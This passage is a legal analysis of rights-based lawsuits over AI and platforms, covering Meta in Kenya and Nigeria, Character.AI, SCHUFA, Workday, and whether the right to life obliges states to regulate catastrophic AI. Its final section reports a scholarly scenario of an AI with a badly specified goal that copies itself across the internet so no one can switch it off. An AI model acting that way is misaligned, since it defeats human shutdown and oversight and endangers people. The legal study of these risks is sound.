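The claim that Meta's algorithm promoted the posts is much closer to the ordinary idea of violating a right than the claim that Meta failed to remove them. By leaving the posts up, Meta would only have failed to stop other people's wrongdoing, but by showing them to more people, it would have contributed to the harm itself. The claimants will have to prove how much the algorithm spread the posts, as opposed to users who shared them, and that the killers acted because of the posts. Meta holds most of the evidence about the algorithm's role.

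Some evidence suggests that Meta knew the risk. Gathimba reports that nearly a year before the war began in November 2020, the UN's special rapporteur on free expression urged social media companies to set up rapid channels for reporting dangerous posts in Ethiopia. She also reports that Facebook preferred milder measures over removing such posts, to protect its user engagement figures. Meta says it has invested heavily in moderation and works with local partners.

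### Why the judge let the case continue

On 3 April 2025 Justice Lawrence Mugambi refused Meta's application to strike out the petition, mainly because Kenyan judges strike out a claim before trial only if it is plainly hopeless. The two sides disputed facts that determined jurisdiction, such as what Meta's contractors had done in Nairobi, and a judge cannot settle such a dispute without hearing evidence. Mugambi also held that the petition fell within the High Court's power to decide whether someone has violated the bill of rights, because it alleged that moderators based in Kenya had made or failed to make decisions that affected human rights outside the country.

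He then certified that the petition raised substantial questions of law, so the Chief Justice must assign at least three judges to hear it. The questions are how far platforms should be responsible for harm done by their AI, whether Meta's AI deliberately treats some regions worse than others, and how far Kenyan courts can deal with digital decisions that cross borders.

Mugambi did not find that Meta had violated anyone's rights. Because of the third question, Meta can also argue about jurisdiction again once the judges have seen the evidence.

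On 12 November 2026 the High Court was due to hear Meta's objections to new evidence that the petitioners want to add. No outcome had been reported by early December. Almost four years after the three filed the petition, no court has heard the merits.

### How good are Meta's objections?

Meta argued that it is a Delaware company with no employees or infrastructure in Kenya, and that its moderation contractor there stopped working for it in March 2023. This is a serious point, because a company shouldn't be subject to the constitution of every country where someone can open its website. But the petition dates from three months before the contractor stopped, and the posts are even older. The petitioners also say that Meta sells advertising in Kenya and pays tax on it.

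The objection would be stronger against an AI company that serves Kenyan users entirely from abroad, because a claimant would have to rely on the harm those users suffered in Kenya. If Meta's connection to Kenya depends on its moderators in Nairobi, a company could avoid Kenyan courts by moving that work elsewhere.

Meta also said that the Kenyan constitution does not apply to events in Ethiopia, where the killing took place and where Meareg and Tekle had opened their accounts. Whether this objection holds depends on the claim. If moderators in Nairobi decided not to remove the posts, the relevant decision was made in Kenya. But nothing suggests that anybody in Nairobi designed the algorithm, so the petitioners' best Kenyan link for the claim about the algorithm is that it showed incitement to people in Kenya. That link is stronger for Tekle than for Meareg's father.

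Meta's third argument was that Facebook's terms send disputes to a federal or state court in California. Kenyan courts usually hold people to such clauses unless there is a strong reason not to. Meta also invoked constitutional avoidance, the doctrine that a judge does not decide a constitutional question if she can properly settle the dispute on another basis. The petitioners replied that they were not suing over a breach of the terms. Their strongest authority is *Bia Tosha* (2023), a dispute between a distributor and a brewer in which the Kenyan Supreme Court held that courts can't ignore alleged constitutional breaches just because the parties have a contract.

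Mugambi held that constitutional avoidance did not remove his jurisdiction, but he said little about the clause itself. Canada's Supreme Court gave fuller reasons in *Douez v Facebook* (2017), a privacy claim by a user in British Columbia. It refused to enforce Facebook's clause requiring users to sue in California, and the judges in the majority cited the unequal bargaining power between the company and its users and the importance of privacy rights.

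The choice of court could decide the case. Section 230, a 1996 American statute, protects platforms from most liability for what their users post. In *M.P. v Meta Platforms* (2025), a federal appeals court applied it to a claim that Facebook's algorithm had helped radicalise the man who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston. Meareg would probably face the same defence in California. Holding him to the clause would therefore likely end his claim, so a Kenyan judge has good reason to look closely at whether he really agreed to it.

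Finally, Meta said that a Kenyan court could not enforce its orders, particularly those about the algorithm. No Kenyan official could check Facebook's code without Meta's help. But the Worldcoin companies erased data in Germany on a Kenyan judge's order, and the petitioners also want money, which a court can award without ordering any change to software.

### The moderators and the government

Facebook moderators in Nairobi have also sued Meta. They worked for the outsourcing company Sama, screening videos of killings and abuse. Daniel Motaung, a South African moderator, brought the first case in 2022, alleging forced labour, union-busting and poor mental health care. In March 2023, 185 moderators sued over their dismissal when Sama stopped moderating content.

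Meta asked the labour court to remove it from Motaung's case because, it said, he had worked for Sama. In February 2023 the judge called the request premature, since Meta's liability was a question of evidence. In the other case, a judge held in a June 2023 interim ruling that Meta was the moderators' main employer. Meta asked the Court of Appeal to suspend that ruling, arguing that the constitution did not apply to it as a foreign company. As counsel in *Meareg* reminded the High Court of Kenya, the appeal judges found this point not even arguable, because the constitution "binds every person within the Republic". In September 2024 the Court of Appeal dismissed Meta's appeals and let the moderators pursue the company in Kenya.

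These rulings also help Meareg, because they undermine Meta's claim that it had no employees in the country. But the employment finding was provisional, and a trial could reverse it. In December 2024 the moderators' lawyers filed medical reports showing that more than 140 moderators had been diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder.

The Kenyan government wants outsourcing jobs and has treated the litigation as a threat to them. In December 2024 President Ruto told a public meeting that the companies had been taken to court and had real trouble, and that the law had changed so that nobody would sue them again. A bill then before the Senate would have made the local outsourcing company, rather than its foreign client, responsible for workers' claims. Gathimba concludes in an opinion piece that the government has effectively taken Meta's side.

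A statute of that kind could make it much harder for workers to sue Meta under employment law. It could not repeal Article 20, and a judge could strike it down if it took away a constitutional right without justification. The state also has its own duty to protect, and a government that shields a company from claims is doing the opposite of what the Human Rights Committee asks. But Kenyans who sue a foreign technology company can't assume that their government will support them the way the Data Protection Commissioner did against Worldcoin.

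Kenyan judges can also act through regulators. In 2026 a court directed the government and health regulators to halt the activities of Rology, a medical firm that had failed to comply with health data rules (Gitonga, *Court blocks Rology operations over health data compliance failures*). Such an order avoids the problem of enforcing a judgment against a company, because the officials who have to obey it are in Kenya.

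### Lagos: accepting the terms is not consent

Section 37 of Nigeria's constitution guarantees citizens' privacy without specifying who must respect it. Since the 1990s, Nigerian courts have accepted that private parties can violate such rights, and claimants can use a special fast procedure to enforce them.

On 25 September 2026, the High Court of Lagos State applied section 37 to Meta's advertising in a case brought by a campaign group and five people who use Facebook or Instagram. Meta profiles users based on their activity on its platforms to choose which advertisements they see. It argued that its terms of service made this profiling necessary to perform its contract with users (Rijo, 2026, *Meta loses Nigerian privacy suit over behavioural ads, must pay $100,000*). Justice A.F. Pokanu held that signing up and accepting general terms is not agreement to be profiled for advertising. The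 judge found a violation of section 37 and five breaches of Nigeria's data protection act, including unlawful transfers of data abroad.

The judge ordered Meta to stop unlawfully processing the claimants' data and to file an affidavit within eight weeks showing that its operations in Nigeria comply with the act. The deadline was 20 November, and there is no public report of whether Meta met it.

The claimants had asked for $200 million and got the naira equivalent of $100,000 between them. That sum is negligible for Meta, so any real effect will come from the orders. The order to stop protects only the claimants, but the required affidavit must cover Meta's data processing throughout Nigeria. Meta can still appeal.

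The judgment came unusually quickly, 254 days after filing, whereas deciding whether the Meareg petition could proceed took more than two years. One reason may be that Meta defended the profiling as lawful, so the judge mainly had to decide a question of law.

Three days after the Lagos judgment, Agbo (2026) reported in *Court dismisses $25 million privacy suit against Meta in Delta* that a Delta State judge had dismissed a woman's claim because she had not provided enough evidence that Meta violated her privacy or processed her data unlawfully. Horizontal effect lets a claimant sue the company, but it does not give her access to the company's records.

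A second Lagos ruling that month may matter more for AI. It concerned Truecaller, an app that identifies callers partly by using the contact lists on its users' phones. *Nigerian court says Truecaller’s consent doesn’t cover contacts* (Eleanya, 2026) reports that the High Court there held that one person's consent cannot justify processing another person's number. The same reasoning could apply to an AI company that trains a model on a user's messages or photographs, since these usually contain information about other people who have not consented.

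### Companies claim rights too

Companies also use constitutional rights in their own defence. In 2026 Facebook's Nigerian company challenged a 60 billion naira penalty from the country's advertising regulator. Business Hallmark's *Court voids ARCON's N60bn penalty against Facebook Nigeria* (2026) reports that the Federal High Court struck it down on 18 June because the regulator had exceeded its powers and breached the company's right to a fair hearing. There is nothing wrong with that result, since a regulator that can fine a company without a hearing can do the same to a newspaper or a campaign group.

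South Africa's constitution gives companies rights to the extent that the nature of the right and the nature of the company allow. The ICCPR protects only individuals, so a company can't complain to the Human Rights Committee in its own name. In the United States, companies have extensive free speech rights, and AI companies have begun to rely on them.

The best-known example is *Garcia v Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024, after months of talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app for conversations with invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google, arguing among other things that the product was defective. The company replied that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words and users' right to receive them.

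In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of the claims proceed. She accepted that the company could rely on its users' rights, but was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The company had compared chatbots to films and video games, which American courts protect, and Conway thought it had not explained why words produced by a language model are expressive in the same way.

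No higher court has reviewed Conway's ruling, because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 on undisclosed terms. A family that sues an AI company in the United States can cite the ruling, but other judges are free to disagree. If they do, the US Constitution would restrict laws on chatbots while giving people harmed by chatbots no claim against the company.

The defence has some merit. Users have an interest in receiving information from a chatbot, and a government that could dictate every answer would have great power over what people read. But a court can protect that interest and still hold a company liable for a dangerous design, such as a product for teenagers with no safeguard for when a child talks about suicide.

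In *Moody v NetChoice* (2024) the US Supreme Court said that a platform is expressing itself when it selects and arranges posts according to its own standards. It left open whether this is true of a feed whose algorithm only follows each user's behaviour. Meta would have less room in Nairobi to argue that its recommendations are protected expression, because Article 33 of Kenya's constitution excludes propaganda for war, incitement to violence and hate speech from freedom of expression. The judges who hear Meareg's petition will still have to decide whether the posts about his father fell into those categories, and whether Meta is responsible for the software that recommended them.

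## How much of the work is done by ordinary statutes?

Many of the claimants who have successfully challenged an AI or biometric system in court relied on both a constitutional or treaty right and an ordinary statute. For people in countries with a bill of rights but few relevant statutes, it matters which of the two decided each case.

### Which law decided each case

| Decision | Decided by | Winning ground |
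|---|---|---|
| *K.W.*, Idaho (2016) | Right alone | Arbitrary formula and inadequate notices |
| *Ewert*, Canada (2018) | Statute alone | Prison service had not checked its risk tools |
| Huduma Namba, DNA and location data (2020) | Right alone | Unnecessary intrusion on privacy |
| SyRI, Netherlands (2020) | Right alone | Secret model made the intrusion disproportionate |
| *Bridges*, South Wales (2020) | Both | No adequate rules, a flawed impact assessment and no proper check for bias |
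| Huduma Namba, rollout (2021) | Both | No impact assessment |
| *Glukhin*, Moscow (2023) | Right alone | No need to use facial recognition on a peaceful protester |
| Worldcoin, Kenya (2025) | Both | Invalid consent and no proper impact assessment |
| Meta advertising, Lagos (2026) | Both | Profiling without consent |

A right was part of the winning argument in eight of these nine cases. In four of them, all against public authorities, the right was enough by itself. The two cases against companies succeeded under a right and a statute together. These nine well-known cases are a biased sample, though, because constitutional rulings attract attention, while employers and lenders can settle ordinary discrimination claims quietly.

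Where human rights and ordinary statutes both contributed, they played different roles. Ed Bridges would have won on privacy alone, since South Wales Police had no proper rules for its watchlists, but the force's duty to find out whether its software was biased came from equality law. In the second Huduma Namba case, the claimants needed both the statute and the right. Only Kenya's Data Protection Act required the missing document, and the state objected that the Act came too late to apply. The judge answered that Kenyans had held the right to privacy since the 2010 constitution, and that the Act gave effect to it.

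Statutes can also influence a ruling that rests only on a human right. The SyRI judges applied the European Convention on Human Rights but interpreted its privacy article using EU data protection principles, such as transparency and collecting no more data than necessary.

A right can override a statute, which an ordinary statute usually can't do. The Dutch parliament had authorised SyRI, so the claimants needed a law that ranks above acts of parliament, as the Convention does in the Netherlands.

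### What a data protection act adds

Article 31 of Kenya's constitution protects privacy in a few lines. The Data Protection Act turns those lines into steps that a company must take before it collects personal data. In the Worldcoin case, the companies had not registered as data controllers and had no lawful basis for collecting the data. The High Court of Kenya held that these breaches of the Act also violated Article 31. Without the Act, the court would have had to decide whether the right to privacy implies any of those steps.

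The Act also creates a regulator, the Data Protection Commissioner, and sets deadlines. A company must submit its impact assessment 60 days before it starts processing data, and the Commissioner has 90 days to finish investigating a complaint. Abrham Meareg's constitutional petition against Meta, by contrast, has waited almost four years for a hearing on the merits.

Kenya's fines are smaller. The Commissioner can impose up to five million shillings (about $39,000) or 1 per cent of a company's annual turnover, whichever is lower, which is negligible for a large technology company. In Nigeria the maximum fine for the most important data controllers is ten million naira or 2 per cent of annual revenue, whichever is higher.

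### When is a credit score a decision?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent.

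In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as *SCHUFA*, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered who makes such a decision when one company calculates a score and another uses it. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and broadly how it was calculated, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

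If the court had accepted that, OQ could not have got an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would not have owed her one and the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court held that calculating the score is itself the decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Such scoring is prohibited unless an exception applies, even if nobody objects.

This test depends on what lenders do. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused consumer loans in almost all cases where the score was too low. Such evidence is more reliable than a decision-maker's own account of how much a score mattered, which the Wisconsin judges accepted in *Loomis*. It is less clear how the test applies to a bank that reads the files of low scorers and lends to half of them. The CJEU also left the German court to decide whether Germany's statute on scoring was a valid authorisation,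 so the ruling did not end credit scoring.

### How much must the company explain?

An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The data protection authority ordered the firm to explain its assessment, and in 2019 an Austrian court found that the firm had not done so. The information the firm had given her suggested that her credit standing was very good.

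The CJEU held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that CK was entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles the firm had actually applied to her data. Sending her the algorithm or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. For example, the firm could tell an applicant that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two more years.

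Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The CJEU held that a firm making that claim must give the material to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. It also found that an Austrian rule generally denying access where it would reveal a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR. Requiring disclosure to a regulator or court is a better solution than the American courts reached in Houston or Wisconsin, because it lets a neutral body check the system without publishing it.

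The CJEU decided both cases under the GDPR, although it described the regulation's purpose as protecting fundamental rights, including the right to data protection in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. A judge in a country without such a statute could derive a similar duty from the right to a fair hearing or to written reasons, but she would have to work out the details herself. Few judges would go that far without a statute.

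CK's case was slow even with a detailed statute. The ruling came more than five years after she won in Austria, and the case then had to go back to a court in Vienna.

### Hiring software and American discrimination law

Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it from 2017 onwards and was rejected every time. He says one rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. The US Constitution does not bind Workday, so in 2023 he sued under federal discrimination statutes, mainly ones passed in 1964, 1967 and 1990.

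These statutes apply to employers, and Workday argued that it was only a software vendor. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the case continue in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) because the statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of one. Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers delegated part of their hiring, including rejecting candidates, to its software.

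Lin tested Workday's argument with a hypothetical vendor that secretly designs its software to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Employers who used it unknowingly would not be liable for intentional discrimination, and if the law did not cover the vendor, nobody would be. She saw "no need to wait for a legislative fix", because Congress had already included agents in the definition of employer. The CJEU closed much the same gap in *SCHUFA*, where the credit agency and the lender could otherwise each have referred the borrower to the other.

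No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminates. The case has moved forward in stages:

- In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Lin allowed notice to applicants aged 40 and over so that they could join the age claim. The test at that stage is little stricter than plausibility.
- In March 2026 she held that the 1967 age discrimination act protects job applicants, as well as employees, from practices with a discriminatory effect. Two federal appeals courts had taken the opposite view, as HR Dive (2026) notes.
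- She dismissed some California claims in the same order but let them proceed after the claimants amended them, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.
- On 10 November 2026 Workday asked her to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse class actions that could cover millions of applicants.

Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday says there is no evidence its AI scored the overwhelming majority of those who joined, and that employers made the decisions. Workday also says applicants reported the same outcomes from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

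If the claimants can't yet prove who was scored, as Workday argues, that is partly because American law gives them few ways to find out. An applicant in the EU can ask a company what data it holds about her, including any score. No general federal statute gives Mobley that right, so he has to get his evidence through the litigation, and Workday says the data his lawyers obtained does not include applicants' ages. Claimants suing another vendor, Eightfold AI, are trying to establish a similar right under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, arguing that an AI-generated profile of a job applicant is a report she is entitled to see and dispute.

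Statutes are also easier to weaken than constitutions. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to claims based on discriminatory effects rather than intent. Mobley can still sue privately, but applicants like him can expect less help from government investigators.

### Data protection laws in Africa

By 2025 about 40 of the African Union's 55 member states had a general data protection law, although some had not yet set up the regulator meant to enforce it. Hennemann's chapter *African data protection laws and artificial intelligence*, completed in January 2021, examined Kenya, Mauritius, South Africa, Ghana and Tunisia. None of the five had data protection rules specific to AI, so the general rules on personal data applied. Some governments have since begun adding AI clauses.

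The general rules are most useful against AI where they limit decisions that no human makes:

| Country and act | Limit on solely automated decisions with serious effects |
|---|---|
| Kenya, 2019 | Prohibited, with exceptions; the company must notify the person and reconsider if she asks |
| Mauritius, 2017 | Prohibited, with exceptions |
| Nigeria, 2023 | Prohibited, with exceptions; the person can ask for human intervention |
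| South Africa, 2013 | Prohibited if based on a profile of the person, with exceptions; safeguards include information about the underlying logic |
| Ghana, 2012 | The person can object in writing |
| Uganda, 2019 | The person can object in writing |

The Ghanaian and Ugandan rules are much weaker, because people who do not know that software is assessing them will not write to object. Kenya's wording is close to the GDPR's, so a Kenyan judge could follow *SCHUFA* and apply the limit to a credit bureau that scores borrowers for lending apps, although CJEU rulings are not binding in Kenya.

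The word "solely" weakens all these laws, because a lender can have an employee approve each refusal and argue that a human made the decision. In Michigan, 44 per cent of the fraud findings with some human involvement were wrong, so a nominal human check does not remove the danger these rules address.

Hennemann also points out that data protection law conflicts with the way AI is developed. The law requires a company to collect data for a stated purpose and keep it to a minimum, but developers want large data sets and can't always foresee what a self-learning system will produce. Data protection law also leaves non-personal data, such as crop or weather records, largely unregulated.

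In February 2025, without a trial, Nigeria's data protection commission ordered Meta to pay $32.8 million over advertising based on users' behaviour on Facebook and Instagram. Meta challenged the order in court, and that October the two sides told the court they were settling. The fine was more than 300 times the $100,000 that a Lagos judge awarded over similar profiling in September 2026, though Meta may have ended up paying much less.

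Regulators are less useful against the police and intelligence agencies, because many data protection acts exempt processing for national security. Someone who wants to challenge those agencies has to rely on the constitution even in a country with a good statute.

### A bill of rights without a data protection law

Namibia was still preparing a data protection law in 2025. Its 1990 constitution contains an enforceable bill of rights and makes the treaties that bind Namibia, including the ICCPR and the African Charter, part of national law.

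If the police in Windhoek started scanning faces in the street, the lack of a statute would help a claimant. Article 13 of Namibia's constitution allows interference with privacy only "in accordance with law", and scanning without specific rules would fail that requirement. However, Article 13 covers the privacy of homes, correspondence and communications, which do not include a face in the street. The claimant could rely instead on Article 17 of the ICCPR, which protects privacy more generally.

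A claim of this kind succeeded in Jamaica. In 2017 its parliament passed a law that required everyone to enrol their biometric data in a national identity system and made refusal an offence. Jamaica had no data protection act at the time. In April 2019 three judges struck down the whole law for violating constitutional rights, including privacy. Parliament passed a replacement in 2021 that made enrolment voluntary. A similar challenge in India succeeded only in part. In 2018, five years before India had a data protection act, its Supreme Court upheld the Aadhaar biometric identity scheme for welfare benefits but struck down a provision that had let private companies use it.

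The claimant would be much worse off against a company. Article 5 of Namibia's constitution requires companies to respect rights "where applicable to them", so she could sue a lending app. But she would have no statutory right to see her score, no data protection regulator to investigate it, and no list of steps the lender should have taken. She would be better off if the software had rejected her for a job, because Namibia's Labour Act forbids employers to discriminate directly or indirectly.

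She would also have a claim against the state. Under the Human Rights Committee's 1988 general comment on privacy, states should regulate computer files by law. A country that has not done so has arguably failed in its duty to protect, and the missing statute would itself be the violation. Namibia accepts individual complaints to the Committee, so she could complain there if Namibian courts rejected the argument. The Committee could call on Namibia to pass a law, but it could not make the lender reconsider her loan.

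## Does the right to life oblige states to regulate dangerous AI?

Article 6 of the ICCPR requires states to protect the right to life by law, and they may not suspend that right even in an emergency. If the lack of a law can itself violate a treaty, the gravest example would be failing to regulate AI that could kill large numbers of people. A government that left such AI unregulated might breach the Covenant even if no one had died yet.

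Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, develop this argument for the worst case, human extinction. The three Hong Kong law academics fear that developers will build a system more capable than people and give it a badly specified goal. Nobody might then be able to switch it off, because it had copied itself across the internet or was running a power grid. They don't claim that this is likely, only that nobody can rule it out and that people may get just one chance to prevent it. Their argument has four steps:

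1. The duty to protect life covers threats from private companies and from sources that are not human.
2. It covers threats that a state can foresee, even if they are not imminent.
3. If the harm could be grave and irreversible, the precautionary principle applies, so a state may not wait for scientific proof before it acts.
4. States must therefore regulate AI that may threaten many lives, including by licensing and supervising it.

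The same steps would apply to less extreme dangers, such as a chatbot that helps someone make a biological weapon. A claimant would find those dangers easier to prove.

### Companies, mudslides and machines

In *General comment No. 36* (2018), the UN Human Rights Committee says states must protect life from all reasonably foreseeable threats, including those from private firms. It expects states to supervise private hospitals, transport companies and security firms continuously, and to draw up, where necessary, contingency plans for disasters such as radioactive accidents and massive cyberattacks that disrupt essential services.

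The duty extends to some harm abroad. A state must ensure that companies based in its territory respect the right to life where their activities have a direct and reasonably foreseeable impact on people in other countries. A country that hosts an AI developer therefore has some duty toward foreigners whom the developer's products might kill, although it is debatable whether the impact is "direct" when a foreign criminal misuses a product.

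Druzin and colleagues rely on *Budayeva v Russia* (2008) for threats that are not human. Mudslides hit the Russian town of Tyrnauz in July 2000, and residents complained that the authorities had neglected the defences and given no proper warning. The European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated the right to life. But the case is of limited use for AI, because the Court gives states more latitude over natural hazards than over dangers that people create. For natural hazards, it also asks whether a clearly identifiable danger was imminent. Because people would have built a runaway AI system, a claimant would do better to rely on the stricter rules for dangerous industrial activities than to compare the system with a mudslide.

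### Does the danger have to be immediate?

The main obstacle to the second step is *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998). A London teacher became obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman. In March 1988, after months of warning signs, he shot Ahmet and killed his father. The family argued that the police should have stopped him. The European Court of Human Rights held that the police must act when they know, or ought to know, of "a real and immediate risk to the life of an identified individual". The family lost by seventeen votes to three (Global Health and Human Rights Database, *Osman v. United Kingdom*). English judges have since described the threshold as "a very high degree of risk" (Deka Chambers, *Failure to remove claims*, 2022).

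A claim about extinction would fail that test because it concerns no identified individual and nobody can say when the danger will arrive. Druzin and colleagues call the test restrictive and argue that courts should read the duty more broadly for threats to society at large. They quote Yuval Shany, who led the drafting of General Comment No. 36 and compared acting at the last minute to "closing the stable door after the horse has bolted".

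The *Osman* test should not defeat a complaint that a state has no rules for dangerous AI. The test decides when the police must step in to protect a particular person. The judges also described a separate and primary duty to have laws that deter killing and officials who enforce them, and the complaint is about this general duty. A state does not need to know who the next victim will be before it passes a law against murder or sets safety rules for aircraft.

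Judges still ask how real the danger was, though. In *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004), methane exploded at an Istanbul rubbish tip in April 1993 and killed nine of the applicant's relatives, who lived in a slum beside it. Druzin and colleagues cite the case to show that states must guard against dangers that have not yet materialised. They state the duty correctly, but the evidence of danger was much stronger than any a claimant could now offer about extinction from AI. An expert report had warned of an explosion two years earlier, and Turkish regulations already required a system to release the gas. The European Court of Human Rights noted that no one disputed that the danger was real and immediate.

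The nearest AI equivalent would be a documented fault that officials ignored. For example, a government laboratory might report that a model on public sale gives working instructions for making a nerve agent, and the ministry might do nothing. A claimant could then rely on *Öneryıldız* almost directly. The case would help her much less if her claim were about the possibility that some future system will escape its developers' control.

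Druzin and colleagues also rely on *Billy v Australia* (2022), in which Indigenous people from low-lying islands in the Torres Strait complained to the Human Rights Committee that Australia was failing to protect them from rising seas. They point out that the Committee considered threats to life ten to fifteen years away. The Committee accepted that Article 6 covers such threats but found no violation of it, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islanders or, if necessary, move them. It did find violations of their rights to private and family life and to their culture, and four members would also have found a violation of the right to life.

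*Billy* therefore supports the second step as a statement of law, but it also lets governments argue that a distant danger leaves time to act. Druzin and colleagues would reply that AI is different, since nobody knows how much time is left and there may be no equivalent of a sea wall once people have lost control. That is reasonable if the claimant can show that later action would come too late, but experts disagree about whether it would in the case of extinction.

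### Acting before the science is settled

Under the precautionary principle, scientific uncertainty does not excuse delay in preventing serious or irreversible harm. Its best-known version is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the 1992 UN conference on the environment. Lawyers disagree about how much the principle requires.

On its weakest reading, the precautionary principle only permits states to act. World Trade Organization judges accepted in 1998 that a government setting health rules may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. A stronger reading obliges states to act. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that states must take precautions over seabed mining where there are "plausible indications of potential risks". The strongest reading forbids an activity until its operator has proved that it is safe.

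Druzin and colleagues favour this last reading for AI. They argue that governments should not let a system onto the market until its potential adverse effects are fully understood, though they concede that the reading lacks enough international support. The International Court of Justice declined to adopt it in 2010, in a dispute over pulp mills on the river between Argentina and Uruguay. It would also be unworkable, because nobody fully understands the effects of even a new medicine, and regulators approve medicines with much less knowledge than that.

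A more basic objection is that the Human Rights Committee endorsed precaution in an environmental context. The instruction in General Comment No. 36 to "pay due regard to the precautionary approach" appears in a paragraph on pollution and climate change. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst argued in 2007 that general international law confines the principle to the environment. Druzin and colleagues reply that treaties on chemicals and biotechnology also use it, and that European Union courts have extended it to public health and consumer safety. The principle can therefore apply outside environmental law, but EU case law does not bind Kenya or Australia.

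The UN Human Rights Committee gives a better reply three paragraphs later, where it says states should not develop and use autonomous weapons that lack human compassion and judgment unless it has been established that their use conforms with Article 6. This is a precautionary rule about AI, and it places the burden of proof on the state that wants the weapon. The African Commission's general comment on the right to life requires meaningful human control over weapons, and that requirement also applies before anyone has been hurt.

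Another paragraph obliges states to take all necessary measures to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction, including to private groups. If a company sold a model that could teach an untrained person to grow a dangerous pathogen, a claimant could rely on that duty without appealing to precaution. But both paragraphs concern weapons, so they offer less support for regulating a system because it might one day pursue its own goals.

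The European Court of Human Rights has also taken a precautionary approach to individual rights. In *Tătar v Romania* (2009), which concerned a gold mine that used cyanide, it found a violation of the right to private and family life because the state had not properly assessed the risks or informed people living nearby. In *Cannavacciuolo v Italy* (January 2025), it extended this approach to the right to life. Criminals had dumped and burned toxic waste for decades in an area near Naples where almost three million people live. The court held that Italy had a duty to protect residents even though science had not established how the pollution affected each of them. It treated investigating and assessing the danger as a central part of that duty.

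*Cannavacciuolo* is the best support for the third step, but scientists in that case agreed that burning toxic waste harms people and were unsure how badly it had harmed particular residents. Druzin and colleagues accept that scientists disagree about whether AI threatens human existence at all. They cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of researchers who work on language software thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as nuclear war. These researchers agreed only that such a catastrophe was plausible, which may be enough to support a duty to investigate but is weak evidence for more demanding duties.

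### Must a state license AI?

In *Budayeva*, the European Court of Human Rights summarised what states must do about dangerous activities. A state's rules must "govern the licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision" of the activity, require those involved to protect people, and provide ways to identify faults. The public must also have access to information about the danger. Druzin and colleagues apply these requirements to AI in their fourth step.

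No human rights court is known to have classed software as a dangerous activity. Software that controls a chemical plant or sets drug doses should qualify easily, because the plant and the drugs already do. A general chatbot is harder to classify, since most people use it for harmless things and its developer may not know what else it can do.

Governments will also point to their discretion. In *Budayeva* the judges left the choice of practical measures largely to the state and said courts must not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden on it. A state could try to meet its duty with compulsory testing, strict liability for developers or criminal penalties, without issuing licences. Druzin and colleagues accept this discretion and leave the form of regulation to others.

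In *Neubauer* (2021), a climate case, Germany's Constitutional Court gave the state wide discretion, holding that it breaches its duty to protect life only if it does nothing or its measures are plainly unsuitable or wholly inadequate. Most governments with a substantive AI safety law would pass that test. A government that had never examined the question would be in a much weaker position, because it would have chosen no measures that it could defend.

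A state's discretion is also limited when the remedy is cheap. Turkey argued in *Öneryıldız* that Istanbul had many urban problems and limited money. The judges accepted that it was not their job to choose the city's policies, but found that the city could have installed a gas-extraction system in time without diverting excessive resources.

The steps a state can reasonably be expected to take will depend on what it controls. Ghana can't license a laboratory in California, but it can check the AI systems in its own hospitals and power stations and plan for a cyberattack that shuts them down. For most states, the duty would mainly require domestic measures like these.

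### What the climate cases established

Climate litigation is the closest comparison already tested in court, because its claimants also asked judges to act on a global danger that lies partly in the future.

| Decision | Who brought it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Urgenda*, Dutch Supreme Court (2019) | A Dutch foundation | The state had to cut emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020 |
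| *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland*, European Court of Human Rights (2024) | An association of older women and four individuals | Switzerland's climate rules violated private and family life |
| Advisory opinion, International Court of Justice (2025) | The UN General Assembly | States have legal duties to prevent significant harm to the climate |

The Dutch judges relied on the rights to life and to private and family life in the European Convention. They held that "immediate" in the *Osman* test means that a risk directly threatens the people concerned, not that it will materialise soon. They also held that the duty covers dangers to the whole population. If other courts applied this reading to AI, it would remove most of the difficulty with the second step.

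The European Court of Human Rights was more cautious in *KlimaSeniorinnen*. It found a violation of the right to private and family life, but did not decide whether Switzerland had also violated the right to life. The court said the right to life applies only when a threat is serious, genuine, sufficiently ascertainable and fairly close in time. It gave states little freedom over whether to aim for carbon neutrality and much more over how to reach it. Switzerland lost because it had missed its 2020 emissions target and had not worked out how much carbon it could still emit.

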